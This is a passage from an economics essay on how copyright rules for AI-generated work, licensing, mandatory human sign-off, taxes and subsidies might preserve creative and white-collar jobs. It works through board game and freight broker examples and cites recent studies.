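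Creators in the model also work for themselves, so those who switch to AI keep what they earn. When AI companies already have plenty of training material, stronger protection for AI output therefore raises creators' total income. Under these assumptions, refusing protection makes creators poorer as a group, even though more of them work by hand. But an employed illustrator's employer owns her output and could keep most of the gain from switching to AI.

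Strong protection for AI output has a less obvious effect in the second period. Yang and Zhang assume that only human work can improve the AI. If companies have used up the older material and can train on new work for free, strong protection encourages people to use AI instead of working by hand, which makes the next model worse than it would otherwise have been. AI companies might then have their own reason to support weak protection. They would lose that reason if they could improve their models without new human work, and Yang and Zhang acknowledge that user feedback may also help.

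In Yang and Zhang's model, the best level of protection for AI output depends on the regulator's aim. When training material is scarce, a regulator who cares only about consumers should give AI output as little protection as possible, while one who wants better AI or the largest total benefit should give it considerably more. Yang and Zhang don't consider the aim of keeping people in work, so their results don't show whether the refusals are good for workers.

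They also cite market evidence from Li, Cheah and Kim, who found in 2025 that prices for AI art projects on large freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after an American court held that AI-generated art could not be copyrighted. This suggests that some clients value copyright more than the falling demand for freelance writing and images seemed to imply. But those clients did not necessarily go back to human artists. Clients who never cared about copyright could now buy AI art more cheaply, which would make hiring a human illustrator harder to justify.

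### Could cheaper work mean more work?

The cost comparison covers a single project, but companies may start more projects when each one costs less. If the board game company cuts its spending on illustrators from $100,000 to $10,000 per game but publishes ten games instead of one, the illustrators' total pay stays the same.

In Lutes, Reimers and Waldfogel consider whether AI could benefit human creators. AI reduces the labour in each work, but it also lowers prices, and customers may respond by buying more. Human creators gain if lower labour costs reduce prices a lot and customers buy much more as a result. Otherwise there is less work for them. Reimers and Waldfogel leave the question to future evidence.

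Reimers and Waldfogel compare AI with digitization, which halved the revenue from recorded music by making piracy easy. New music kept appearing because recording and distribution had also become much cheaper. Publishers and studios are bad at predicting hits, so when lower costs let them take more chances, some of the additional works turn out to be very good. This is good for audiences, but it does not show that musicians were better paid. Reimers and Waldfogel accept that AI could push many creators into other jobs, as the camera did to portrait painters, while consumers benefit.

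A tenfold increase also seems unlikely in many markets, because people have limited time to play board games or watch films. When a company can generate games almost for free, its competitors can too. Each new game would then probably earn less, and exclusive rights to it might be worth less than the $10,000 of human work needed to secure them.

Works that are cheap to make may not need copyright, as Tang and others told the Copyright Office. If the game company makes $10 on each copy, it has to sell 10,000 copies to recover $100,000 spent on artwork, but only 500 to recover $5,000. It could sell 500 before a rival had printed any copies. Reimers and Waldfogel say there has been little study of whether AI works need copyright.

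The value of exclusivity also depends on the cost of enforcing it. In another chapter of Lutes, Joshua Gans explains that suing many small infringers is usually more expensive than suing a few large ones, and the small ones may be unable to pay damages. A game company might therefore put a low value on the copyright in its artwork, even if thousands of people constantly print copies at home.

### How many jobs could the rules affect?

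Authorship rules can affect a job only if the employer wants exclusive rights in what the worker helps to make. Industry employment totals are a poor guide to the number of such jobs, because the total for film studios includes accountants and security guards, while an illustrator who works for a bank is counted under banking.

The number of white-collar jobs is a rough upper limit on how many jobs the rules could cover, though it may leave out some performers and laboratory staff. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, according to a chart in Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*. Most have little to do with copyrights or patents. If a fifth did, which is only a guess, the rules would apply to about 6.4 million people. If employers complied in the cheapest way and a tenth of the pay survived, as in the starting figures for the board game, the rules would preserve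 the equivalent of full pay for about 640,000 jobs, or 2% of the white-collar total. If employers hid their use of AI instead, the rules would preserve no pay.

A November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. AI may explain part of it, as may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

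The study can't isolate the effect of authorship rules. The human authorship requirement applied throughout the country for the whole period, so there is no earlier period or group of exempt states to compare against. The total also mixes jobs in which employers need copyright with a much larger number in which they don't. If the requirement saved 50,000 illustrators' jobs, nobody could pick them out of the 31.9 million total, which might look much the same without them.

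Britain could offer a better test if it repeals its protection for computer-generated works. Researchers could then compare hiring before and after the repeal, in occupations where employers rely on copyright and in similar ones where they don't. The comparison would still be difficult if AI improved a lot in the meantime.

The study found that in industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. The authorship rule may not help these young workers. A company that needs only $10,000 of human work on a project will probably give it to an experienced illustrator who can do it quickly, so the rule would preserve some work for her but not for the beginner who might eventually have replaced her.

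### Licences, human sign-off, taxes and subsidies

Governments could require or reward human work in other ways, and the same formula can be used to compare them. The last column uses the board game's starting figures, except where noted.

| Policy | Employer keeps all the human work if | What this would take |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship rule | *w* ≤ *c* + min(*V*, *m*, *qL*) | *V*, *m* and *qL* of at least $95,000 each |
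| Licence or mandatory sign-off | *w* ≤ *c* + min(*m*, *qL*) | *m* and *qL* of at least $95,000 each |
| Tax *t* on AI use | *w* ≤ *c* + *t* + min(*V*, *m*, *qL*) | A tax of $85,000 |
| Wage subsidy *s* | *w* − *s* ≤ *c* + min(*V*, *m*, *qL*) | A subsidy of $85,000 |

A licensing law reserves certain work for qualified people, as California's new rule for lawyers does. An employer can no longer avoid the requirement by giving up exclusivity, so *V* drops out of the formula. This matters greatly for the forty freight brokers, whose employer has no copyright to lose, but not for the board game company, for which *V* was never the smallest amount. A licence can also raise *L*, since a professional who breaks the rules may lose her career. If that would cost her $2 million, even a 5% chance of getting caught makes her expected loss $100,000. However, licensing is expensive for customers and can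 shut out people who would do the work well but cannot afford the training.

Mandatory sign-off lets AI do the work but requires a person to approve it, so the number of jobs it protects depends on how long each approval takes. Suppose a freight broker works 2,000 hours a year and spends fifteen minutes on each contract. She handles 8,000 contracts a year, and forty brokers handle 320,000. If AI negotiates the contracts and a broker glances at each one for a minute, three brokers can approve them all. An inspector can't easily tell whether the brokers read the contracts.

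The government could limit each broker to 8,000 approvals a year, and an inspector could check the count. That would preserve all forty jobs, provided the company did not move its contracts to another state. The limit would not make the brokers review contracts carefully, but holding them personally liable for bad ones might. A broker who can lose her savings has a good reason to refuse a doubtful contract, and her refusal matters to the company if it can't ask someone else to sign. If the AI became much better than her at spotting bad contracts, her approval would become a formality again.

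A tax on AI use is harder to avoid by lying about authorship, at least if AI companies pay it and pass it on in their prices. The tax would have to be $85,000, or seventeen times the price of the AI artwork, for the game company to keep all its illustrators. The company would then buy no AI artwork, so the tax would raise nothing. A subsidy would protect the illustrators equally well but would cost the government $85,000 per game. If the AI version earned $120,000 more, the tax or subsidy would have to rise to $205,000.

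A smaller tax raises money without changing the company's decision. At $5,000 per project, taxing twenty companies that had each replaced $100,000 of human work would fund one $100,000 job. Taxing profits would raise more. The company saves $85,000 when it switches from illustrators to AI with the minimum human contribution. If the government took half of that, the company would still switch because it would keep the other half, and the tax from between two and three such companies would fund a job.

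According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education, and he thinks full employment should take priority over cash payments. He argues that workers can demand better wages and conditions when employers have to compete for them.

Publicly funded work such as teaching addresses bargaining power more directly than an authorship rule does. An illustrator who could earn a decent living as a teacher can refuse a bad offer from a game company, even if the company barely needs her. This depends on the government continuing to pay for the teaching job. It has a stronger reason to do so if it needs her to run its schools than if it could use an AI tutor and save her salary.
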